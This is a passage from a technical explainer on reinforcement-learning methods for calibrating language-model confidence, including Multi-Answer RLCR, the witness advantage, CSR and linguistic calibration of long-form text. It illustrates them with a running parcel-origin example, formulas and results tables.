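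The two findings are compatible, since fresh reasoning adds variation that doesn't appear when the chain of reasoning is fixed. Some of that variation may be legitimate. If one response finds the song title in a paragraph and another guesses it, the guess warrants less confidence, even though both titles are right. But a user who receives one response can't tell a well-founded confidence of 0.5 from a random one.

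The reward does little to remove random variation in stated confidence. If the stated confidence varies around p with a standard deviation s, the expected reward falls by s². A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, while at a confidence of 0.6 the reward for a right answer is 1.2 higher than for a wrong one.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether confidences in competing answers were consistent. If some responses give "Leeds, 0.8" and others "York, 0.6", the confidences total 1.4, but they should total at most 1 because only one city can be right. The researchers averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 1. On other datasets they exceeded 1, but by less than the correctness-trained model's totals did.

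### What a calibrated number leaves out

This test requires responses that name different cities, but RLCR does not reward the model for continuing to produce them. A model that names Leeds, York and Hull with their true frequencies, and always states its confidence accurately, receives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.24 per question. A model that always responds "Leeds, 0.6" receives 0.36. The optimum is still to give a single answer, as it was under the plain correctness reward, but the stated confidence is now accurate.

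That number is enough for deciding whether to check before sending the van, but not for deciding whom to call next. The reward depends only on whether the named answer is right and on the confidence stated for it, so, like the zero-one score, it is unaffected by how the remaining 0.4 is divided among the alternatives. The reward could score those alternatives only if the model stated them too.

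## Can a model learn to state several answers with a probability for each?

One way to make the alternatives count is to have the model write them down. In Multi-Answer RLCR, which Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, the model reasons once, lists K different answers and states a confidence for each. With K = 3, a response about the parcel might end with "Leeds 0.6, York 0.3, Hull 0.1". The reward is the number of right answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences,

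Σᵢ cᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward. A list that repeats an answer earns nothing.

### The best list to give

Suppose answer i is right with probability pᵢ. Its squared error averages (qᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), as it did for a single answer, so the model does best by stating pᵢ for every answer on the list. Each honestly stated answer then adds

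pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K

to the expected reward. This amount grows with pᵢ, so the best list contains the K most probable answers, each with its own probability. With K = 2, an honest list of Leeds and York earns 0.675 on average, while an honest list of Leeds and Hull earns 0.535. With K = 3, the honest list of all three cities earns 0.82, and the sharpened one (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) earns 0.77.

How the model ranks the alternatives now matters too. A model that swaps the probabilities of York and Hull loses about 0.03, whereas single-answer RLCR does not score those two probabilities. If the list covers every possible answer, the squared errors add up to the Brier loss for the whole distribution. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the probabilities of the listed answers.

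The reward counts each correct answer in full but averages the squared errors, so it gives accuracy more weight relative to calibration than RLCR does. With K = 3, raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.02 under RLCR, which strengthens the incentive to improve on hard questions. But a confidence that is too high by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by only 0.013, a third of the reduction under RLCR.

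### One right answer or several

If only one answer can be right, the confidences should sum to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability that the right answer is not on the list. Puri and colleagues encourage this with a separate reward for correct formatting, which they withhold from any list whose confidences sum to more than 1. If several answers can be right, the sum can exceed 1. For example, a model asked to name cities in Yorkshire could list Leeds, York and Hull with a confidence of 0.99 in each.

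They trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on one task of the first kind and two of the second:

- HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. Each has a single right answer, which the model often can't determine.
- DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions. The reference answer is a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that the symptoms make plausible.
- MBPP programming tasks, where any program that passes the tests is right.

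On DDXPlus, a confidence of 0.4 in tuberculosis is an estimate of how likely tuberculosis is to appear on the reference list, which may contain nine conditions, most of which the patient doesn't have. A doctor who wants the probability that the patient has tuberculosis would need a model trained on confirmed diagnoses.

### Results on the three tasks

The table compares training a model to give one answer with training it to give a list, with and without the confidence term. For the single-answer models, the list is three independent samples. Set-level ECE measures the gap between the model's confidence that at least one answer on the list is right and how often that happens.

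| Task and training | Right answers per list | Top answer right | Top-answer ECE | Set-level ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis:** one answer, correctness | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 | – |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 | – |
| List, correctness | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| List, RLCR | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **HotpotQA:** one answer, correctness | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.48 | – |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | – |
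| List, correctness | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| List, RLCR | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| **Code:** one answer, correctness | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.56 | – |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.53 | – |
| List, correctness | 1.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| List, RLCR | 1.38 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The method's best results are on medical diagnosis. Adding the confidence term cut set-level ECE from 0.13 to 0.02 and barely changed the number of correct answers. Writing one list took 510 tokens on average, compared with 1,378 for three separate RLCR responses. Puri and colleagues also collected 30 answers per patient from each of the two models trained for correctness. The list model gave about eight different diagnoses per patient, and the single-answer model gave about four.

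Training the model to give several answers made its top answer less accurate, with 43% right compared with 55% for single-answer RLCR. This is possibly because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so a right answer in third place counts as much as one in first. The model's confidence in its top answer is well calibrated but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier loss was 0.24, and stating 0.43 every time would have given 0.245.

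On code, training the model to list several answers raised the top program's accuracy from 27% to 48% under RLCR. This overstates the gain from training, because the untrained model already reached 37% when prompted for a list. Calibration improved but stayed poor. The Brier loss for the top program was 0.38, whereas assigning every top program a confidence of 48% would have given 0.25.

Variety in code is also easy to overestimate, because two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ. Puri and colleagues give the example of three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them both convert the numbers to text and compare lengths. The third counts digits by repeated division, and wrongly reports that 0 and 5 have different numbers of digits.

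The first column also calls for caution. The formula for this measure, which the paper calls coverage, divides by K and so gives a share, but the code figures exceed 1 and must be counts. For diagnosis, an appendix reports coverage falling from 0.78 at K = 2 to 0.62 at K = 5, while the main text reports that the number of right diagnoses rises with K. These can both be true if the appendix gives shares, but then its 0.68 at K = 3 would mean about two right diagnoses per list, while the table gives 0.79. For the first model on HotpotQA, the list contains a right answer 17% of the time, but a single answer drawn from it is right 19% of the time, which is impossible unless the two figures come from different samples.

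### Confidence in a whole list

When only one answer can be right, the probability that the list contains it is the sum of the listed answers' probabilities. Set-level ECE uses this sum as the model's confidence in the list, so it can't detect whether the model has swapped the probabilities of York and Hull, which leaves the sum unchanged.

When several answers can be right, Puri and colleagues use

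1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K).

This is the probability that at least one answer is right if the answers are independent, which diagnoses rarely are. Suppose a model gives two conditions a probability of 0.5 each, and both numbers are correct. The formula gives 0.75. But if the two conditions always appear on the reference list together, the chance that at least one appears is 0.5, and if exactly one of them always appears, it is 1. In either case, the model would have a set-level ECE of 0.25 even though both of its probabilities are correct.

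In one printed example, the trained model lists pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The formula turns these into a confidence of 0.71 in the list, but those numbers are compatible with any value from 0.45 to 1. The set-level ECE of 0.02 shows only that the formula worked well on average for these patients, perhaps because positive and negative dependence cancelled out. The error for individual confidences, pooled over all three places on the list, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This is better evidence that the method works for diagnosis, because it requires no assumption about dependence between the diagnoses.

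### When the right answer is not on the list

On HotpotQA, the list version of RLCR had a top-answer ECE of 0.31, much worse than the single-answer version's 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its confidences sum to 1. Because much of the evidence was missing, the right answer was on the list only 27% of the time, so a calibrated model's confidences would have summed to about 0.27 on average.

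The lists can't all have summed to 1, because set-level ECE would then have been 0.73. The reported 0.44 implies an average sum of at most 0.71. But the tendency also appears on DDXPlus, where no rule limits the sum. The confidences in the example above add up to exactly 1, although two of the three conditions are on the reference list.

Puri and colleagues attribute the problem to a strong tendency in the starting model, which training did not explore enough to overcome. The reward probably contributes, because it penalizes this tendency only mildly. If the true probabilities of three listed answers are 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, stating 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead lowers the expected reward by about 0.06, while getting one more answer right adds about 1.

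A model that always makes its probabilities sum to 1 could still be calibrated if its list included an option for the correct answer not being listed. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, which Puri and colleagues describe as concurrent work, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) ask the model for every plausible answer plus "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. During reinforcement learning, a response whose probabilities don't sum to 1 gets a reward of −1. The table gives the ECE of three trained models, averaged over HotpotQA and a set of clinical cases. The middle column is for models that give two guesses, each with a confidence.

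| Starting model | One confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.299 | 0.206 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.254 | 0.153 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.232 | 0.137 | 0.078 |

Accuracy differed by less than two points between the methods. To test the effect of the "None of the above" option, Wang and colleagues removed it from the prompt of two untrained models. On the same questions, ECE rose from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. The option is therefore a promising fix for Multi-Answer RLCR on HotpotQA, although neither group tested the combination.

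These results concern only the top answer. The training reward follows RLCR, and the paper describes the final answer as the one with the highest probability. A model that states "Leeds 0.6, York 0.3, Hull 0.1" would then receive the same reward as one that states "Leeds 0.6, York 0.1, Hull 0.3", and the evaluation would not distinguish them either. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 makes the model consider alternatives, which improves the probability it gives its top answer, but it isn't rewarded for dividing the remaining probability correctly among the other answers. The multi-answer Brier term does reward that.

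Listing alternatives can also hurt when a problem has only one natural line of reasoning. On olympiad mathematics, asking an untrained Qwen3-4B for a distribution instead of one confidence lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. Training raised accuracy to 74.0% and lowered ECE to 0.205, slightly better than the ECE of 0.229 for the model trained to state one confidence.

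### Asking for a list without training

A user can ask an existing model for a list of answers with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" and reports that this increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

Their explanation for the missing diversity starts from the people who rate responses. Suppose raters favour familiar text, so that the reward contains an extra term α log π₀(y), where π₀ is the starting model. With the usual penalty of weight β for leaving that model, the optimum becomes

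π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the response's real merit. Among equally good responses, training therefore sharpens the distribution. If α equals β, for instance, the effect is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings. Raters did prefer the more typical one, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality.

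A prompt for one joke then returns the most typical joke, while a prompt for a list returns the most typical list, which contains some variety. One of the paper's examples fits this account closely. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times. When asked instead for five lists of 20 states with probabilities, it included California five times and covered 20 states in total. If no list repeated a state, all five contained the same 20.

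Adding probabilities to a list of answers seems to add little variety. On 40 questions with many right answers, asking for one answer at a time produced 10% of the right answers on average, asking for a plain list produced 64%, and asking for a list with probabilities produced 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) makes a similar comparison with prompts that request up to 50 answers. With probabilities, coverage rose from 88.6% to 89.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 89.8% to 84.3% for GPT-4o.

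Diversity is also a different goal from calibration. The experiment with 40 questions measured how close the answers came to a uniform distribution, which would be the wrong target for the parcel. On 300 factual questions, the researchers checked that accuracy did not fall (33%, against 31% for direct answers), but they did not check whether answers with a stated probability of 0.25 were right a quarter of the time. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that a model that states a distribution well may not sample answers in those proportions.

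### Sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction fixes the coverage the user wants and lets the number of answers vary. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard procedure. The user chooses a score for how badly an answer fits a question, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it, and computes it for the right answers to n held-out questions. With these scores sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold for a permitted error rate α is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The set for a new question contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

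Suppose there are 99 past parcels, 60 from Leeds, 29 from York and 10 from Hull. With an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. Under the honest model, the right answer's score is 0.4 for a Leeds parcel, 0.7 for York and 0.9 for Hull, so the threshold is 0.7 and the set is Leeds and York. Under the sharpened model, the scores are 0.10, 0.92 and 0.98, so the threshold is 0.92 and the set is again Leeds and York.

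The procedure thus corrects the coverage of an overconfident model without retraining it. The guarantee holds whatever the model's probabilities are, provided that the new question is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. But the sets are guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time only on average over questions, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of question than for others. The sets also don't include a probability for each answer, so a user can't tell that Leeds is twice as likely as York. The model of Puri and colleagues does give each answer a probability, but its list always has K entries and carries no guarantee.

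For open-ended questions, researchers usually build the set from sampled answers, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes. They sample the model repeatedly, group the outputs by meaning and apply the threshold to the groups. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 85% of questions, no threshold can produce 90% coverage. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the "matchability ceiling". To account for it, *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees coverage only when the permitted error rate is above a minimum that depends on how often sampling produces no acceptable answer. The lists on HotpotQA face the same limit, since better confidences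 would indicate that the right answer is probably missing but would not add it to the list.

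## Can a model learn to sample its answers with the right frequencies?

A model that writes "Leeds 0.6, York 0.3, Hull 0.1" may still name Leeds almost every time a user asks for a single answer. *Sample What You Say* measures this gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked for one toss, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Yet the model correctly named the distribution's family and parameters at least 90% of the time for five of the six distribution families tested.

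The model can name a distribution without being able to list its probabilities or sample from it accurately. When a prompt asked for a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the listed probabilities were about as far from the target as the model's samples.

The coin also shows why restoring diversity is not enough, since here the model should be less random. Changing the temperature can't help either, so the model's own probabilities have to change. A higher temperature moves the probability of heads from 67.8% toward 50%, and a lower one moves it toward 100%.

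### Why one score for the whole group gives no signal

Only the frequencies over many tosses of the coin can be right or wrong, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference, called the rollout's advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that rollout.

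If every rollout receives a score computed from the whole group, every advantage is zero, because the group's average equals that score. Suppose that nine of ten rollouts name Leeds and one names York. The total variation distance between these shares and the target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.3, so each rollout would receive −0.3, which is also the average. *Sample What You Say* recorded a gradient of zero at every step of a ten-step trial of this method.

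Comparing several groups for the same prompt does produce a signal, but the score is then improper. In one of the paper's examples, one common outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 rare ones share the remaining 0.1. A model that always gives the common outcome is at a distance of exactly 0.1 from the target. A model that samples perfectly does slightly worse, with an average distance of 0.106, because 64 draws can't reproduce so many small probabilities. Training with this score left the median distance at its starting value of 0.55 on most of the training targets.

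### The witness advantage

*Sample What You Say* instead bases each rollout's reward on its own answer. Let q(x) be the target probability of answer x, and let fᵢ be the share of the other rollouts that give the same answer as rollout i. The reward is

Aᵢ = 2 × (q(xᵢ) − fᵢ).

The paper calls this the witness advantage, after the "witness function" that statisticians use to show where two distributions differ. The advantage is positive if the answer is too rare among the other rollouts and negative if the answer is too common. For a model that names Leeds with probability 0.90, York with 0.08 and Hull with 0.02, the average reward is −0.60 for Leeds, +0.44 for York and +0.16 for Hull.

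A short calculation shows where this leads. Let p(x) be the model's probability of answer x, and write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which the parameters must move to raise a quantity fastest. Training moves the parameters along ∇log p(x) for each sampled answer, in proportion to its reward. Answer x comes up with probability p(x), and on average the share of other rollouts that match it is also p(x). Since p(x)∇log p(x) = ∇p(x), the average update is

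Σₓ p(x) × 2(q(x) − p(x)) × ∇log p(x) = Σₓ 2(q(x) − p(x)) ∇p(x) = −∇ Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))².

So on average, training reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target. The expected Brier loss is this squared distance plus a constant, so training with the witness advantage amounts to training on the Brier score, with the model's sampling frequencies as the forecast.

Including each rollout in its own count would penalise rare answers most and push the model toward its most common answer. Suppose a model names Hull 10% of the time, as it should, and produces ten rollouts. If a particular rollout names Hull, the expected share of Hull among all ten is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so Hull would look overproduced by 0.09. For Leeds, the same error is only 0.04.

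Subtracting the group average in GRPO brings back a smaller push toward the most likely answer. With 64 rollouts per group, the best distribution for the parcel is 0.604, 0.299 and 0.096. With eight, it is 0.644, 0.294 and 0.061. With two, the frequencies cancel, leaving a linear reward that is highest when the model always names Leeds. Large groups are therefore necessary, and the experiments used 64 rollouts per group.

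The size of the reward matters too. A simpler version uses only the reward's sign, +1 for an answer that is too rare and −1 for one that is too common. It worked about as well on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes. In a group of 64 rollouts, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 gets +1 if no other rollout matches it and −1 if any does. The same is true for a target of 0.01, so in both cases training pushes the probability up to about 0.011. On Zipf distributions, which have a long tail of rare outcomes, the median distance from the target was 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full reward.

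### What the training achieved

The main run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families of distribution and took about an hour on one graphics processor. The tests drew at least 500 samples per target and measured "excess" distance, which is the total variation distance minus the amount that a perfect sampler would show by chance. (For 500 parcels, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.02.)

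The median excess fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training targets outside the Zipf family, and from 0.483 to 0.161 on targets from the same families with new parameters. The table gives the results for 100 targets from five families absent from training. Its last two columns show general ability, as measured by MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions) and IFEval.

| Method | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
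|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Prompt for a list with probabilities | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the log score | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Nearly two thirds of the error on unfamiliar families remained, so the model did not learn a general ability to sample from whatever distribution a prompt describes. Even for the coin, the trained model gave heads a probability of 4.1%, which is far better than 67.8% but still eight times too high. On the training targets, most of the remaining error came from binomial and Poisson distributions, where the samples were too spread out.

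The supervised baseline, which maximises the expected log score against the stated probabilities, beat the witness advantage on the training targets and on new parameters (0.094 against 0.161). However, it damaged the model's other abilities, especially following instructions. The comparison is weak evidence about the log score itself, because the two methods also differ in whether the model learns from its own samples.

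A second set of experiments used tasks closer to the parcel question, such as drawing a ball from an urn with stated proportions of each colour, or answering an opinion question as someone from a given country would. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of these kinds, and 56% to 69% when the model had to infer the probabilities, for example from the balls in the urn. The second result is more useful for calibration, since real questions rarely state how likely each answer is. MMLU fell by 2.1 points in these runs, more than the paper's margin for noise.

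### When only the right answer is known

The witness advantage requires someone to supply the target distribution. Older methods also require this, in a looser sense. *Sample What You Say* describes two of them, GFlowNet fine-tuning (Hu and colleagues) and distributional control (Khalifa and colleagues), which train a model toward a distribution over whole texts. A reward or a set of constraints defines that distribution. A constraint might require, for instance, that a given fraction of the texts have some attribute. But most questions come with only an answer key, which gives one right answer and no probabilities.

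An answer key turns out to be sufficient. Let c be 1 if the sampled answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's own probability of that answer. The reward is

c − p.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, credit this reward to eve-rlcd, an open project that trains a small model to choose among options listed in the prompt. They show that the average update is

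Σₓ p(x)(c(x) − p(x)) ∇log p(x) = Σₓ (c(x) − p(x)) ∇p(x) = −½ ∇ Σₓ (p(x) − c(x))²,

where c(x) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The last sum is the Brier loss on that question, so the update follows half its gradient.

Over many parcels, c averages 0.6 for Leeds, 0.3 for York and 0.1 for Hull. The sharpened model's average rewards are therefore −0.30, +0.22 and +0.08, half those under the witness advantage. When the model samples the three answers at the right frequencies, each has an average reward of zero, so training does not favor Leeds. Under the plain correctness reward, Leeds always has the highest average.

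The average reward is a poor measure of progress here. An honest model averages 0, while one that names the cities with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 averages 0.03. Training still leads to the honest model, because the update treats each reward as fixed, even though changing p also changes the rewards. Using the full gradient of the average reward instead would produce a model that is too uncertain.

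Sampling is unnecessary when the options are listed and the right one is known. Antunes and colleagues point out that applying the scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. They do this for their own model, which routes court letters to the right office. They would use the reward when a system learns only whether its own choice was right. For example, a clerk who sends a letter to the wrong office can't tell from the result which office was correct.

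Their results also show that training with a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration on new material. They trained their model with the sum of the log and Brier scores. On held-out synthetic multiple-choice questions, its average confidence was 0.865 but its accuracy was 0.678, and its ECE was 0.188. Fitting a temperature on separate questions reduced the ECE to 0.033. The same temperature worsened the log score on public datasets, so the correction did not carry over to other kinds of question.

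### From listed options to free-form answers

A sampled reward would be most useful for free-form answers, because nobody can list every answer class and compute its probability. But p is also harder to obtain for these answers. The probability of one complete output can't serve as p, because a long piece of reasoning may have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Subtracting that from c leaves the ordinary correctness reward and removes the protection against overconfidence.

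The witness advantage suggests using the share of the other rollouts that give the same answer as a substitute. Suppose six of eight rollouts name Leeds and two name York. If the parcel came from York, each York rollout would get 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and each Leeds rollout 0 − 5/7 ≈ −0.71. If it came from Leeds, each Leeds rollout would get 1 − 5/7 ≈ 0.29 and each York rollout 0 − 1/7 ≈ −0.14. A correct answer gets less when most other rollouts are also correct, which keeps the model from drifting toward Leeds on every question.

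The derivation by Antunes and colleagues covers only a choice among listed options, and eve-rlcd scores only such options. A related method by Park and colleagues works on generated answers, but only numerical ones. According to *Sample What You Say*, it scores a group of predicted numbers against the correct number with a proper scoring rule, then rewards each rollout based on how much it improved the group's score.

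Extending the idea to answers in words would require grouping outputs by meaning, which is difficult. If a judge failed to merge two wordings of Leeds, each would look rarer than Leeds actually is, and training would reinforce both too strongly. Small groups of samples would also be a problem. If the model gives Hull a probability of 0.02, about 85% of groups of eight samples contain no Hull, so the reward would seldom reinforce Hull directly.

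### Rewarding agreement among right answers

Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), a method from Yu and colleagues, also compares each rollout with the others in its group, but it does so to make right answers agree and wrong answers vary. A correctness reward alone gives every wrong rollout 0, whether or not the wrong answers agree. A model can therefore learn to repeat one mistake until it seems as certain as a correct answer. CSR adds a bonus equal to the share of other rollouts that agree with a right rollout, or that disagree with a wrong one. The weight of this bonus relative to the correctness reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

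With a weight of 1, and with s as the share of other rollouts that give the same answer, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | Right rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the Brier score | 1 − s | −s |
| CSR | 1 + s | 1 − s |

The Brier reward and CSR both discourage wrong rollouts from giving the same answer. But the Brier reward is lower for a correct answer that is already common, while CSR's reward is higher.

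Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs. They used eight rollouts per question in training, then measured confidence by semantic entropy over 16 samples. The table gives average ECE, then average AUROC, on HotpotQA and three other question sets. For Rewarding Doubt, the figures are for a single answer and its stated confidence.

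| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Rewarding Doubt | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.108 / 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.111 / 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.743 | 0.206 / 0.748 | 0.133 / 0.802 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

CSR had the best averages for all three models, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt was negligible for Mistral. Its average accuracy was within two points of that of the models trained for correctness. The gap was larger for Llama on HotpotQA itself, where accuracy rose from 19% to 27% with CSR and to 31% with the correctness reward alone.

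The improvement in ranking is more convincing than the improvement in calibration. CSR also had the highest average AUROC under the four other definitions of confidence that Yu and colleagues tried. But with the classifier fitted to predict correctness, Llama's ECE was 0.031 after CSR and 0.029 without any training, so a developer who only wanted calibrated numbers from Llama could have fitted the classifier without training the model. CSR still raised the AUROC under that classifier from 0.750 to 0.792, because agreement had become a better sign that an answer was right.

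The bonus can't replace the correctness reward. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the bonus alone, its HotpotQA accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 questions. A model that is usually wrong can collect most of the bonus by giving a different wrong answer every time.

### Is the CSR reward proper?

Suppose a model can know only that one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and that it gives the 60% answer with probability a. When that answer is right, the right rollouts agree with a share a of the others, and the wrong rollouts disagree with the same share. Every rollout therefore gets a bonus of a. When the other answer is right, every rollout gets 1 − a. The expected bonus is

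0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a.

The expected bonus is 0.52 for a model that samples its answers with the right frequencies and 0.60 for one that always gives the likelier answer, so the bonus is improper. Adding the correctness reward doesn't help, because its expected value has the same formula.

In a large group, the bonus doesn't affect the update because every rollout gets the same bonus, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the average, just as it removed the score for the whole group. With eight rollouts, a wrong rollout gets 1/7 of a point more bonus than a right one because each rollout is left out of its own bonus calculation, but this is much smaller than the 1 point for being right. Training therefore still leads the model to give the likelier answer every time. Semantic entropy would then give the model a confidence of 1, although it is right only 60% of the time.

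With more than two answers, the bonus does affect the update. If answer x is right with probability q(x), the model gives it with probability p(x), and the two parts of the reward have equal weight, a rollout with answer x gets on average

1 − p(x)(1 − 2q(x)).

If one answer is more than 50% likely to be right, the optimum puts all the probability on it. A CSR-trained parcel model would therefore name only Leeds. If no answer reaches 50%, the optimum spreads the probability in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q(x)). For four answers with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The formula also assigns probability to answers that are certainly wrong. If "Paris" were added as a fifth answer with a true probability of 0, it would get 0.09.

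This may explain why CSR improved ECE despite being improper. Before training, the three models answered only 19% to 25% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and all were overconfident. For many of these questions, no answer was more than 50% likely to be right, so the reward would have encouraged the model to spread its answers out. That lowers its measured confidence where it was too high. But on questions where the model has a 60% chance of being right, the same reward encourages certainty.

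## How can long texts, human opinions and agents' runs be scored for calibration?

The methods so far score single answers that are either right or wrong. But a biography makes dozens of claims, there are many ways to write a good summary, a survey question about vaccines has no right answer, and an agent may take fifty steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. To score calibration in cases like these, researchers first have to decide what the model is predicting and what counts as the outcome.

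### Long texts, scored through a reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the forecasts a reader makes from a text instead of the text. Someone asks a model for a text, reads it, and later faces a question that the text bears on. The reader's probabilities for the possible answers are the prediction, and the true answer is the outcome. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes from its texts are calibrated. Any proper scoring rule can score these forecasts, and the paper uses the log score.

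Suppose a model's report puts the parcel's origin at 60% Leeds, 30% York and 10% Hull. A reader who adopts these numbers has an expected log score of −0.90. If the report names only Leeds, the reader will give York and Hull almost no probability, and the score will be very low four times in ten. The reward therefore depends on how the text divides probability among the alternatives, unlike RLCR's reward for a single stated confidence. It also avoids the "Paris" loophole that made the log score unsafe for stated confidence, because the score depends on the probability given to the true answer and ruling out Paris does not raise it.

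Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from TriviaQA. A commercial model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject. The base model wrote several paragraphs per request, and a commercial model merged them into one that stated how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would include those figures. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught the model to state how often each claim would appear in its samples.

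The next stage was reinforcement learning, with the log score of the reader's forecast as the reward. Human readers would have been too slow, so two small models replaced them. One listed the answers that a paragraph offered to the question, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both had learned from a larger commercial model that simulated a reader. Because the second model judged each answer separately, its probabilities could sum to more than 1, and the policy might have learned to write paragraphs that made every answer look likely. The reward therefore subtracts λ times the gap between the sum and 1. Multiplying honest probabilities, which sum to 1, by 1 + ε raises the log score by log(1 + ε), which is less than ε, but the penalty lowers the reward by λε. Inflating the probabilities therefore always lowers the total reward when λ is above 1.

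The table compares the result with a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning to be factually correct. SciQ is a set of science exam questions that were not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA, human readers | ECE, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.3% | 0.367 | 0.404 | 0.439 |
| Merged paragraphs | 61.0% | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.313 |
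| Merged paragraphs, then log score | 64.7% | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.213 |

The reader was simulated in every column except the fourth. As in the RLCR experiments, the model trained for correctness is an easy baseline to beat, because readers evidently treated its answers as certain. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on merged paragraphs. Merging eight paragraphs at test time, without the two training stages, gave an ECE of 0.112. The fully trained model did slightly better with a single paragraph, but its ECE on biomedical questions was still 0.342.

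These figures depend on the reader. Band and colleagues told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which real readers wouldn't do. The two kinds of reader agreed closely, which is reassuring, but many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%, so the same text can be calibrated for one and not the other. The reward scored each paragraph only on the question behind the request, so it did not directly cover the paragraph's other claims.

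### Long texts, scored claim by claim

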